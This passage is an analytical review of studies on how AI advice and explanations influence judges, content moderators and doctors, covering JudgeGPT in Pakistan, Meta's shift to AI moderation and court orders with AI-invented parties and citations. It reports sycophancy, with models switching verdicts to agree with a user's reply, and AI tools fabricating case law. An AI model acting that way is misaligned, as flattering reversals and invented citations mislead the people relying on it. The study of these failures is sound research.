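Some of this influence is legitimate, because parties argue their case so that the judge will consider points they might otherwise miss. When an advocate model received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, it beat the same model without the summary in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore mattered, but Suttle and Lillis could not determine how much the style of the argument added. They also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Neither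 ranked GPT-4o as the weakest advocate, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive.

No human judges took part, so any effect on them has to be inferred. In a hypothetical case, a landlord's lawyer files an excellent brief and the tenant, who has no lawyer, files a poor one. The AI recommends ruling for the landlord, citing a real clause in the lease and reasoning soundly from it. With a better brief for the tenant, it might have recommended the opposite and given equally sound reasons. The judge sees only one rationale, which presents the result as following from the law and the facts. According to The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds*, the researchers warn that people with better lawyers or more powerful AI advocates would have a systematic advantage.

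Skilled advocates also sway human judges, and Suttle and Lillis have no figures on whether they sway judges or an AI more. But a judge who reads both briefs can see that the tenant's is badly argued and look for the point it missed. Judges are less likely to notice the poor argument if they start from the AI's rationale.

Arguing with the AI may not expose the problem either. Suttle and Lillis gave models arguments against the models' own earlier verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11% of cases when the prompt did not mention its earlier verdict, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to that verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. GPT-5.1 switched less often when its earlier verdict was included (11%) than when it was not (17%). A judge whose objection leads an AI to change its recommendation may therefore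 have learned very little about whether the objection was right.

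## Experiments on content moderation decisions

Researchers have rarely run experiments with professional content moderators, and usually pay internet users to judge posts instead. The main exception is a 2024 experiment with 25 Snapchat moderators, and nobody appears to have published a newer one with professionals.

### Arguments for either verdict

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), Wang, Hee and colleagues gave an early demonstration that an LLM's explanation can change whether people see a post as hateful. They used 100 tweets that three annotators had already labelled, and the annotators had split two to one on half of them. They told GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not, so half of its explanations argued for the wrong verdict. The 2,400 participants, all in the United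 States, rated tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

One tweet suggested banning Nazis before worrying about what its author tweeted. Its label was "not hateful", and two of the three people who saw it without an explanation agreed. GPT-3's explanation was that the tweet was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology. Of the three people who read this explanation, two rated the tweet 4 out of 5 for hatefulness.

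The table gives average ratings for the shorter of two styles of explanation.

| GPT-3's explanation | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Without explanations, harmless and hateful tweets were 0.80 points apart. If GPT-3's explanations had always supported the right verdict, the gap would have been 1.21 points. If they had always supported the wrong one, the two kinds of tweet would have been almost level, with harmless tweets at 3.64 and hateful ones at 3.57. The explanations could help or harm, depending on the verdict they supported. A tool in actual use would choose the verdict itself and should be right much more than half the time.

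Wang and colleagues also report that explanations made people misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but this figure is less reliable than the ratings. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority verdict of three people who read an explanation differed from that of three people who read none. Panels that small will often disagree by chance. If each person had an 80% chance of giving a tweet's usual verdict, the two panels would differ on about 19% of tweets even if nobody read an explanation. The study had no second panel without explanations to measure this chance disagreement.

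The researchers' remedy was to show both arguments side by side, which returned average ratings almost exactly to their level without explanations. This removed the harm, but also the help that a correct explanation gave. Verdicts on individual tweets still changed often when the arguments were short. They changed less when GPT-3 had reasoned step by step, but those pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated them did not scroll to the end. Reading a pair of that length takes about 43 seconds at an ordinary pace, while the Snapchat moderators spent an average of 18 seconds on a whole post.

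Later work with a newer model found a modest benefit. For *BiasX* (2023), 454 crowd workers judged 30 posts, 20 of them chosen because they were hard. Some workers saw explanations from GPT-3.5 giving the group a post targeted and the stereotype it implied, or the reason an apparently offensive post was harmless. On subtly toxic posts, GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while expert-written ones raised it by 7.2. Only 60% of GPT-3.5's explanations for those posts were correct. For one toxic post that GPT-3.5 labelled harmless, 39.8% of workers shown its explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those without an explanation.

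### Miller's case for evaluative AI

Wang and colleagues showed both sides of a single yes-or-no question. Evaluative AI extends the idea to any number of options and withholds the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) introduced this approach by describing two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most AI tools that give explanations work like Bluster, but when Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

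Miller's argument rests on research into how experts decide. They use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each. A recommendation disrupts this process by fixing their attention on one option. An explanation of the recommendation may also not give experts the information they need. A doctor wants to know what is causing the symptoms, but the explanation is about what caused the AI's output. And if the doctor doubts the recommendation, an argument for it is little help in assessing the alternatives.

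The audience's preference for Prudence does not prove that people decide better with it, and the first tests gave conflicting results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that an evaluative design made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than a recommendation did, with slightly more underreliance. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement when people estimated whether someone earned more than the median income. Its participants had to click a button to see the evidence for or against, and they made little use of it, whereas Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start.

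Miller recommends the approach for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions when the person has time to explore. Most of a moderator's work doesn't meet these conditions, but the approach suits a user who reports one illegal post.

### Reporting illegal posts with and without a recommendation

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluative AI on the task of reporting illegal content. The 450 participants, recruited online in Germany, were ordinary users, not moderators. Such reports matter to moderators because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to accept them, and a report under the wrong law can send a case through the wrong process.

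Each participant went through a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal. To report a post, they chose the provision of German law that it broke, marked the legal elements and the words that met them, and said what the platform should do. The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of 150. One group saw a single provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. Another saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. The third had no AI help.

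The two groups with AI received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. The researchers planted three types of error. A post that calls foreigners parasites and says they should be driven out is incitement to hatred.

- A **near-miss** error pointed to a closely related provision, such as public incitement to crime.
- An **overbroad** error pointed to a related provision that was too general, such as the one on insults.
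- An **out-of-scope** error pointed to an irrelevant provision, such as forgery of data.

In the evaluative group, the wrong provision came with the stronger supporting arguments, so the display was tilted towards the error without recommending it.

| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose the correct provision | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong: chose the correct provision | 46.0% | 74.0% |
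| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is one of the largest effects of any design in this field. Near-miss errors misled people most, and the evaluative design helped most against them. People rejected out-of-scope errors much more often with or without the design, and the statistical estimates suggest it added little or no protection there. This pattern is useful because readers can dismiss an absurd suggestion unaided but may need the competing arguments to reject a plausible one.

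The first two rows of the table show the following rate and the recovery rate. If these rates held elsewhere, the evaluative design would produce more correct reports than the single suggestion whenever the AI was right less than about 86% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the single suggestion would produce about three more correct reports per hundred. However, the small difference between the designs when the AI was right could be due to chance. If it was, the evaluative design would be at least as accurate at any level of AI accuracy.

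Some of the 28 points may be due to the highlighting rather than the arguments, because the single suggestion was already highlighted on the list and people often leave a default as it is. A group that saw the same suggestion and rationale without the highlight would have separated the two effects. The two illegal posts were also variants of the same case, so participants who received the correct advice first had a hint about the second post. The accuracy analyses compare only the two AI groups, so they don't show whether either did better than people working alone.

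The evaluative design did not help people justify their choices. Two trained annotators rated each written rationale for legal completeness, proportionality, depth and overall quality, and found no reliable difference among the three groups. According to the paper's abstract, a single suggestion can make rationales worse, but unaided participants scored slightly lower than the others on all four measures. The form required everyone to mark the legal elements and quote evidence, which may have helped all three groups equally.

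Choosing the law better did not make people more restrained either. After overbroad errors, 91.7% of the evaluative group asked for a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of the other AI group, though the difference could be due to chance. Sekwenz and colleagues count these requests as over-removal, but the posts were illegal, so asking a platform to remove them is not obviously excessive.

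### Professional moderators

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw only the text for a third of the posts. For another third, they also saw the general policy rule that the post supposedly broke. For the rest, they saw a structured explanation that highlighted words in the post and labelled them, for example as the target of an attack or as a dehumanising comparison. The explanations came from human annotations, not an LLM, because the researchers considered the best available model too inaccurate.

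The general rule made no difference to speed. Afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they had looked at it only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored it. They already knew the policy, and the rule was too general to help them judge a particular post. Structured explanations saved an average of 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4%. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes out of four hours. Nine of the 25 moderators were significantly faster with them and three were slower. All three had started with the structured explanations, so they may still have been getting used to the task. Most moderators (84%) preferred the structured format.

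A moderator can save time because the highlighting leads straight to the words that matter, or because they stop reading the rest of the post. Decision times alone cannot distinguish between the two, and overall accuracy, which did not change significantly, helps little. Since 90% of the posts broke the rules, a moderator who called everything a violation would have scored 90%, and the best score without explanations was 92%.

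The 10% of posts that broke no rule are a much better test, because the explanations wrongly suggested that they did. In one, a woman quoted a sexist insult to reject it. The planted explanation correctly labelled the insult but left out the label for her rejection. A moderator who trusted the highlighting would have removed her post. Yet accuracy on these posts did not fall significantly either. Each moderator judged about 80 of them in each format, so a large drop would have been visible, but a drop of one or two percentage points might not have been.

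This is encouraging evidence that professionals can use an explanation without following it blindly. They may have resisted the errors because they knew the policy, or because a few labels are easy to check against a short post. Nobody has yet tested whether they would also resist a fluent paragraph of the kind that swayed the readers in Wang and colleagues' survey.

In other settings, slower decisions can be better. Workers in the *BiasX* experiment took four or five seconds longer to decide when they saw full explanations, and expert-written explanations made them more accurate. Workers who saw only the name of the targeted group also took about four seconds longer, but they did not become more accurate.

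Several seconds a post adds up to a lot of time on a large platform. Kath and colleagues describe a proposal for LLMs to handle easy cases quickly and give human experts detailed reasons only on hard ones, such as posts whose intent is ambiguous. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tests letting people decide in advance where to trust the AI. 240 crowd workers wrote keyword rules, and the model's verdict counted only for comments that matched a rule. The comments the model flagged under these rules were more often truly toxic than those it flagged alone. When the comments came from a different source than the model's training data, the rules still helped, but the combination did worse than keyword rules used without a model. A platform such as Meta, which is replacing human review with AI, also has to decide where a model is reliable enough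 to act without a person.

### Pointing out what the advice missed

An explanation can also describe what the existing advice has overlooked. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM to write such explanations. They rewarded it for naming features of a text that, combined with the existing recommendation, made a better decision possible than the recommendation alone. Features that merely supported the recommendation earned no extra reward.

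In a preregistered experiment, 232 people in the United States each judged whether the last reply in 28 chatbot conversations was toxic. They always saw a recommendation based on the verdict of one demographic group of human annotators. For a quarter of the conversations, they saw only this recommendation. For the others, they also saw an AI verdict, features chosen by an older method, or the new model's signals. Each signal included the name of a feature (such as promoting violence), a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation.

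| Shown with the recommendation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% |
| AI verdict without reasons | 48.2% |
| Features from the older method | 48.0% |
| Signals about what the recommendation missed | 60.9% |

The signals raised accuracy by 11 points, while the recommendation alone had no effect, although it came from a model that predicted the labels well. This is good evidence that the content of an explanation can matter more than the answer it accompanies. But the benefit varied a lot between participants, and even 60.9% accuracy is low for a question with two possible answers. In the researchers' wider data, the recommendation alone matched the correct label 84.7% of the time, so participants would have done far better by copying it, unless the conversations in the experiment were unusually hard.

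### When reasonable people disagree about the label

Accuracy near 50% may also mean that the participants and the annotators had different ideas of what "toxic" means. The correct label was the annotators' majority vote, and a participant who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong. The other experiments have a similar problem, because someone had to decide the right answer in each.

| Experiment | Source of the right answer |
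|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, tweet labels | Majority of three annotators |
| *BiasX* | Existing labels, with hard posts checked by the researchers |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | German court cases, adapted by the researchers |
| Calabrese and colleagues | Crowd workers' labels, adjusted to Snapchat's policy |
| Guo and colleagues | Majority of a larger pool of annotators |

A majority label does not show how close the vote was. In the sample that Wang and colleagues used, the average annotator agreed with the final label on only 83% of tweets, even though their own vote had helped to decide it. A participant who scores 80% on such tweets may have no real errors to correct. More oddly, the Snapchat study scored professionals against labels from crowd workers, although platforms normally treat the professionals' decisions as the truth.

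The choice of labels can also favour one group of participants. More liberal participants in the *BiasX* experiment scored higher than more conservative ones on every type of post. The scores don't show whether this was because they were better at recognising prejudice or because they shared more of the researchers' views about what counts as prejudice.

An AI explanation can raise measured accuracy just by teaching people what the annotators thought. Suppose that 60 of 100 competent moderators would remove a post and 40 would leave it up, so the majority label is "remove". If all 100 read an AI rationale for removal and 90 then remove the post, accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. If the rationale had instead persuaded 30 moderators to leave the post up, accuracy would have fallen to 30%. In both cases, 30 moderators gave up a defensible reading of the rule. The signals in the experiment by Guo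 and colleagues could have worked partly this way, by showing participants which features the annotators cared about. Giving all participants the annotators' definition of toxicity before they started would help to rule that out.

Calabrese and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by treating the written policy as the standard, reasoning that a platform has to make one decision about each post. This is reasonable for a platform, because its users can fairly expect the same treatment for the same words. Agreement among moderators is therefore valuable in itself, even when the platform could reasonably have chosen a different rule. But a policy that bans "demeaning" speech still requires moderators to decide what is demeaning, and if they all read the same AI rationale, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the decision is right.

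Researchers can measure overreliance by using posts on which trained moderators agree before seeing any advice, such as a post whose writer quotes an insult aimed at them to reject it. On contested posts, the change in people's ratings after they see an explanation is more informative than a count of errors, provided that a comparison group rates the same posts twice without one. Calabrese and colleagues cite evidence that people who aren't professional moderators often change their minds about a post over time, even without new information.

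## What happened when courts, clinics and platforms adopted AI

The largest experiment on AI in the courts took place in Pakistan, where judges used an AI assistant on their own cases. Mehmood and colleagues worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial courts based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. The average judge in the experiment decided 115 cases a month and had another 143 pending. Delays in such a system also harm people, so a tool that speeds up judges could be worth having even if it sometimes misleads them.

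### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes by keyword and gives the model the question and the ten best-matching passages. The answer cites the passages in footnotes that the judge can open. The researchers randomly divided about half of the country's trial judges (1,559 judges from 118 district courts) into three groups.

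| Group | Judges | Average use after 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | Nearly 60 logins, over 200 prompts |
| JudgeGPT with a general course | 180 | About 20 logins, under 50 prompts |
| General course only | 182 | No access |

Both courses consisted of six 90-minute online lectures with assignments. The targeted course taught judges to use JudgeGPT for drafting, summarising and research, and to check its answers against the sources. The general course covered technology and law, including the biases of AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT. Judges who had been taught to use the tool used it at least four times as much as those who had not.

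District courts resolved more cases when more of their judges had JudgeGPT and the targeted training. At median exposure, where about 20% of a district's judges had both, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200.

This estimate comes from comparing districts before and after March 2024, when the first wave of judges got both the tool and the targeted training, so the researchers can't say how much of the gain came from each. They could not compare the three groups because the court records end in December 2024, and the two groups on the general course did not start until February 2025. A district's exposure also depended partly on how many of its judges had volunteered, and courts with enthusiastic judges may have been speeding up anyway. However, districts with high and low exposure were similar beforehand, and the gain remained when the researchers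 left out any one region.

If the trained fifth of judges resolved all the extra cases in an average district, they each resolved about 32% more than they otherwise would have (1,848 on top of 5,840). They sent JudgeGPT roughly five prompts a week and did not report working longer hours. The tool may well have helped, but I would not expect a gain this large from such light use, so other differences between the districts probably contributed.

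### How training changed what judges asked

Judges with the targeted training used JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarising documents than judges who had taken only the general course. They used it less for open legal questions, those not tied to a particular statute or precedent. The targeted training had recommended editing and summarising as valuable and fairly safe uses, and had warned that LLMs are especially prone to hallucination on open legal questions.

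These tasks differ in how much work it takes to check the answer. A judge who asks an AI to make her own paragraph clearer knows what it is supposed to say, so she can quickly see if the meaning has changed. If she asks when a confession is admissible, she may have to do the legal research herself to find out whether the answer is right. Summaries fall in between. She can check each sentence against the document, but she has to read the whole document to find out what the summary omits.

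Judges still used JudgeGPT for a lot of riskier work. Of about 270,000 prompts, nearly 60% asked for an explanation of law, procedure or legal concepts, and about a fifth asked it to carry out something the judge had already decided. Another fifth, more than 50,000 prompts, delegated substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning with little input from the judge. Some of those answers may have been wrong, and judges may have adopted some of the wrong ones, but classifying the prompts does not measure how many.

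### Whether appeals and writing scores could reveal adopted errors

Mehmood and colleagues used appeals as one check on the quality of decisions. At median exposure, appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4. This estimate is too uncertain to show an improvement, but it is evidence against a large rise in decisions that the losing side thought worth challenging.

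Appeals reveal much less about errors that a judge has adopted from a convincing AI rationale. The losing side has to suspect a mistake and be able to afford a challenge, and a rationale that convinced the judge may also convince the loser's lawyer. Clearer writing could reduce appeals without making decisions more accurate.

The appeal rate also depends on which extra cases the courts resolved. On the reported figures, appeals in an average district would rise from about 565 a year to 596. An extra 1,848 ordinary cases would produce roughly those 31 additional appeals. But if the extra cases were simple ones that nobody appealed, all 31 came from the rest of the court's work, where appeals would have risen by about 5%. The overall rate would be the same either way. Reversals by a higher court would be better evidence, but they may take several years.

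Judges on the courses also submitted rulings from before and after the training. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, compared each judge's earlier and later rulings for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It preferred the later ruling in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the targeted training and 42% for judges without JudgeGPT, but the analysis covered only 259 judges and the difference could be due to chance. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared a sample of the rulings agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%), so the model's scores do measure something that lawyers recognise as quality.

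A ruling can be clear and well argued while misdescribing what a witness said. Comparing two rulings won't reveal this error, because the evidence is in the case file. A fluent but wrong argument from an LLM might even raise a ruling's score.

The readability and length of rulings did not change reliably, but judges with JudgeGPT may have cited fewer statutes and precedents. Rulings by judges without the tool contained an average of 7.4 such references. The estimated average was 2.9 lower for judges with the tool and targeted training, and 2.6 lower for those with the tool and the general course. Neither estimate is reliable alone, but a joint test suggests that chance is unlikely to explain both (p = 0.037). The judges may have cut unnecessary citations, or they may have given less support for their conclusions.

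To find adopted errors, experienced judges would have to recheck a random sample of case files without knowing who had used AI. Researchers did something similar with the debt claims in Los Angeles. In Pakistan, reviewers could directly compare error rates across the three groups.

### How American and British judges use AI

Legal research, which the Pakistani course treated with caution, is the most common use of AI among American federal judges. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the AI tools listed in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

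Among the judges, 30.0% used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Among others working in their chambers, the figures were 39.8% and 16.7%. Judges used specialised legal products, such as Westlaw's AI-assisted research, more than general chatbots. A product that searches real case law should be less likely to invent a case, but it can still cite a real one that doesn't support the point, as CORA did with medical sources.

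Court administrators had not offered AI training to 45.5% of these judges, and another 15.7% were unsure whether it had been offered. When training was available, three in four attended. About a third of judges allowed or encouraged staff to use AI, 17.6% discouraged it without forbidding it, 20.4% forbade it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Without a policy, a judge may not know that a clerk's memo began as an AI answer. American courts have had to withdraw rulings that contained invented material.

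The sample was random, but the judges who replied may not be typical. They might have been more interested in AI than the others, or more willing to admit using it. If none of the 390 who didn't reply used AI, the true share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 61.6% figure is much less certain than the random sampling might suggest. Jaitley and colleagues also received replies from only six appeals court judges.

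Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, describe focus groups held in 2025 with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. Several had tested AI on cases they knew well. In one test, the AI had evidently found the right case, but it invented citations and gave the opposite of what the court had decided. The judge called this dangerous because "if you didn't know the answer was wrong, it looked very plausible". Judges normally research points they don't already know, so they would be much less likely to notice such errors.

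The judges disagreed about where AI would be safe to use. One wanted it to write the parts of a judgment that set out the facts, the law and the arguments, leaving only the decision to the judge. Others said this might suit an appeal, where an earlier court has established the facts, but not a trial, where the judge has to work out who is telling the truth. Another thought AI might reduce confirmation bias because it has no information about which answer the judge expects. That advantage disappears if the judge's question reveals the expected answer, and in Pakistan about a fifth of prompts came from judges who had already reached a conclusion.

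One participant proposed giving half the judges AI and comparing how often each group's decisions were appealed. Another objected that it would take 500 years to collect enough data. Pakistan's trial courts handle so many cases that the amount of data was less of a problem there than the limits of what appeals can show.

Some judges also feared deskilling. One was concerned that AI summaries may stop judges from coming across documents that don't fit the expected story, as they sometimes do when browsing case papers. Another worried that junior colleagues who generate model answers never practise the skills they would need to criticise those answers. These fears are reasonable, but the focus groups did not measure anyone's skill.

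### Deskilling in colonoscopy

The best-known attempt to measure deskilling is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks suspected polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy. It gives no written reasons, so the study provides evidence about deskilling but not about the effect of AI explanations.

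After the AI was introduced, doctors used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after, measuring the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
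| After AI, working without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, working with it | 734 | 25.3% |

After doctors adopted AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas when working without it fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall was entirely due to a decline in their ability or attention, about six in every hundred patients went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found. These doctors were experienced, so they might be expected to retain the skill better than trainees.

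But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients may have differed in other ways. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier. If the AI helped at all, either the doctors' own detection had fallen by more than the AI added, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

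The workload in the study also rose by 74%, from 795 colonoscopies in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. If the doctors were more hurried or tired, they could have missed more adenomas for that reason alone.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill acquired over years. The doctors may instead have become used to watching for the AI's marks and looked less carefully on days without them. The result is the same for the patient, but the cause matters a lot to the hospital because a habit of attention might recover within weeks, while a lost skill would need retraining. A stronger study would randomly choose which centres got the AI first and regularly test every doctor without it, including after several months without access.

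### Meta's move to AI review

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has gone further than the courts and clinics, because its LLMs make many moderation decisions instead of advising a moderator. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a plan, announced in March, to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology has consistently done better than the company's existing systems in tests. Under the plan, people will continue to write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the most complex and consequential decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

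The *Financial Times* reported in June that LLMs had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta plans for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, attributes the plans to four people familiar with them and says the 50% replacement happened during 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement to 2025, which would mean much of the change came before Meta's announcement.

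Meta says its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. It reports that in early tests, one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another, it says, stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The new systems also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. The reported savings are billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that cost is the reason for the change.

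AI also has benefits for reviewers. In a post quoted by RTÉ, Meta says AI can take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which can be psychologically harmful work.

The claimed improvements are large, and the experiments with moderators give no reason to assume that people would do better. But an overall improvement can hide worse results for some users. For example, if human reviewers made 80 mistakes in major languages and 20 in smaller ones, an AI that made 57 and 30 would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the smaller languages.

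In November, some Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the company's moderation AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts it should have left up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and said that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Meta replied that users can still appeal, and denied that it treats people differently because of their politics. Employees can see failures that a company's test results leave out, but they may be defending their jobs, and a handful of accounts can't establish an error rate.

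*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from the news site bdnews24, also reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase fits the employees' complaints, but it may also reflect political events or more people reporting takedowns to the group. The count does not separate AI decisions from human ones, or mistaken takedowns from justified ones.

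The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, supports the change in principle. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the plan could reduce wrongful removals and give users better explanations. They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and ask for regular audits, independent oversight and published test results. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces a study that will draw on confidential early access to Meta's system. Among other things, the Board is asking when an LLM should pass a case to a person and how companies should test these systems.

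### What is left for human reviewers

If an LLM makes most of the decisions, people mainly judge appeals, the hardest cases and the data used to train and test the model. None of these is representative of the full set of decisions.

Appeals reveal some wrongful removals but few wrongful decisions to leave a post up, because a person whose threat stays online has no reason to complain. The target may report it, but only if they see it and think reporting is worthwhile. People who post in a language that Meta handles badly may also be the least able to appeal. A reviewer who sees the LLM's verdict and rationale before judging an appeal could repeat the original mistake, much as participants did in the experiments.

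People should be most useful on hard cases, and reviewers may have time to think about these once they no longer have to review thousands of obvious ones. But their results will look worse. Suppose reviewers make mistakes on 4% of easy posts and 30% of hard ones, and one post in ten is hard. Their overall error rate is 6.6%. If an LLM handles all the easy posts, the reviewers' error rate rises to 30%, although nobody has become less competent. A manager who compared that with the LLM's error rate on easy posts might conclude that the remaining reviewers should be replaced too.

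Reviewers who never see ordinary posts could also lose their sense of how people normally talk, which helps them recognise when a phrase has become a threat or when a group has started using an old insult affectionately. Nobody has measured this kind of deskilling in moderators, and the colonoscopy study is too different to show whether it happens.

According to heise online, Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals. The models can learn a great deal from these decisions, but they can also repeat the reviewers' consistent mistakes. If reviewers regularly treated quoted slurs as attacks, an LLM trained on their decisions may do the same. A test based on those reviewers' judgements would then count the LLM's mistakes as correct.

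The training data also goes out of date as slang and political disputes change, so the model needs new human decisions, but fewer people are now making them. If those people see the LLM's answer first and tend to agree with it, its mistakes can enter the training data looking like independent human judgement.

Meta could avoid some of this by having people judge a random sample of ordinary posts without seeing the LLM's verdict. If the error rate is around 5%, measuring it to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 posts. A company of Meta's size could easily review that many to get one overall figure, but to find out whether the system works in a particular language, it would need a sample that large in that language and enough reviewers who understand it.

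## Court rulings that contained material invented by AI

On 23 July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. Both later explained that a staff member had used AI. There is no evidence that either judge was persuaded by an AI's argument, so the cases are better examples of failed review than of a judge relying too much on advice. But they show in unusual detail how a false statement can get from an AI system into a court's official reasons.

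### The Mississippi restraining order

In June 2025, a group of teachers, professors, students and parents challenged House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks a measure briefly until the court can hold a fuller hearing. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, describes the errors in it:

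- The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, and two defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles.
- It stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programming because of the law.
- It attributed four phrases to the law, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in it.
- It cited sworn statements from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist.

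These were all false statements about the case itself, so anyone with the court file and the text of the law could have caught them without legal research. The state's lawyers did so within two days. The court then replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version backdated to 20 July. News From The States reported that the state asked the court to restore the original to the docket, arguing that an appeals court would need a complete record. Wingate refused and called the errors clerical. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he relied on the rule that courts may correct inadvertent errors that don't affect the substance of a ruling.

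The corrected order also contained invented material. Five days later, Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?* that they could not find one of the cases the order cited, a 1974 appeals court decision called *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. A law professor told them that the public would probably never learn what had happened unless an appeals court demanded an explanation, because lawyers can't question a judge the way a judge can question them.

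Wingate (2025) explained the mistakes after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley (2025), wrote to him. The judge said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to summarise public information on the docket. He said drafts in his chambers normally went through several levels of review, including a tool for checking citations, but this early draft should never have reached the docket. By "clerical", he said, he had meant that the mistakes came from a failure to confirm information and did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result.

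This explains how the first order was issued, but not the second. If the corrected order was the reviewed final version, the reviewers failed to notice that it cited a case that does not exist. If it was the early draft with corrections, the chambers had fixed only the errors the state complained about. Wingate did not mention the *Cousins* case in his letter, although reporters had raised it 12 weeks earlier. He also did not say whether he had read the first order before it was issued under his name.

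### The Fifth Circuit's decision

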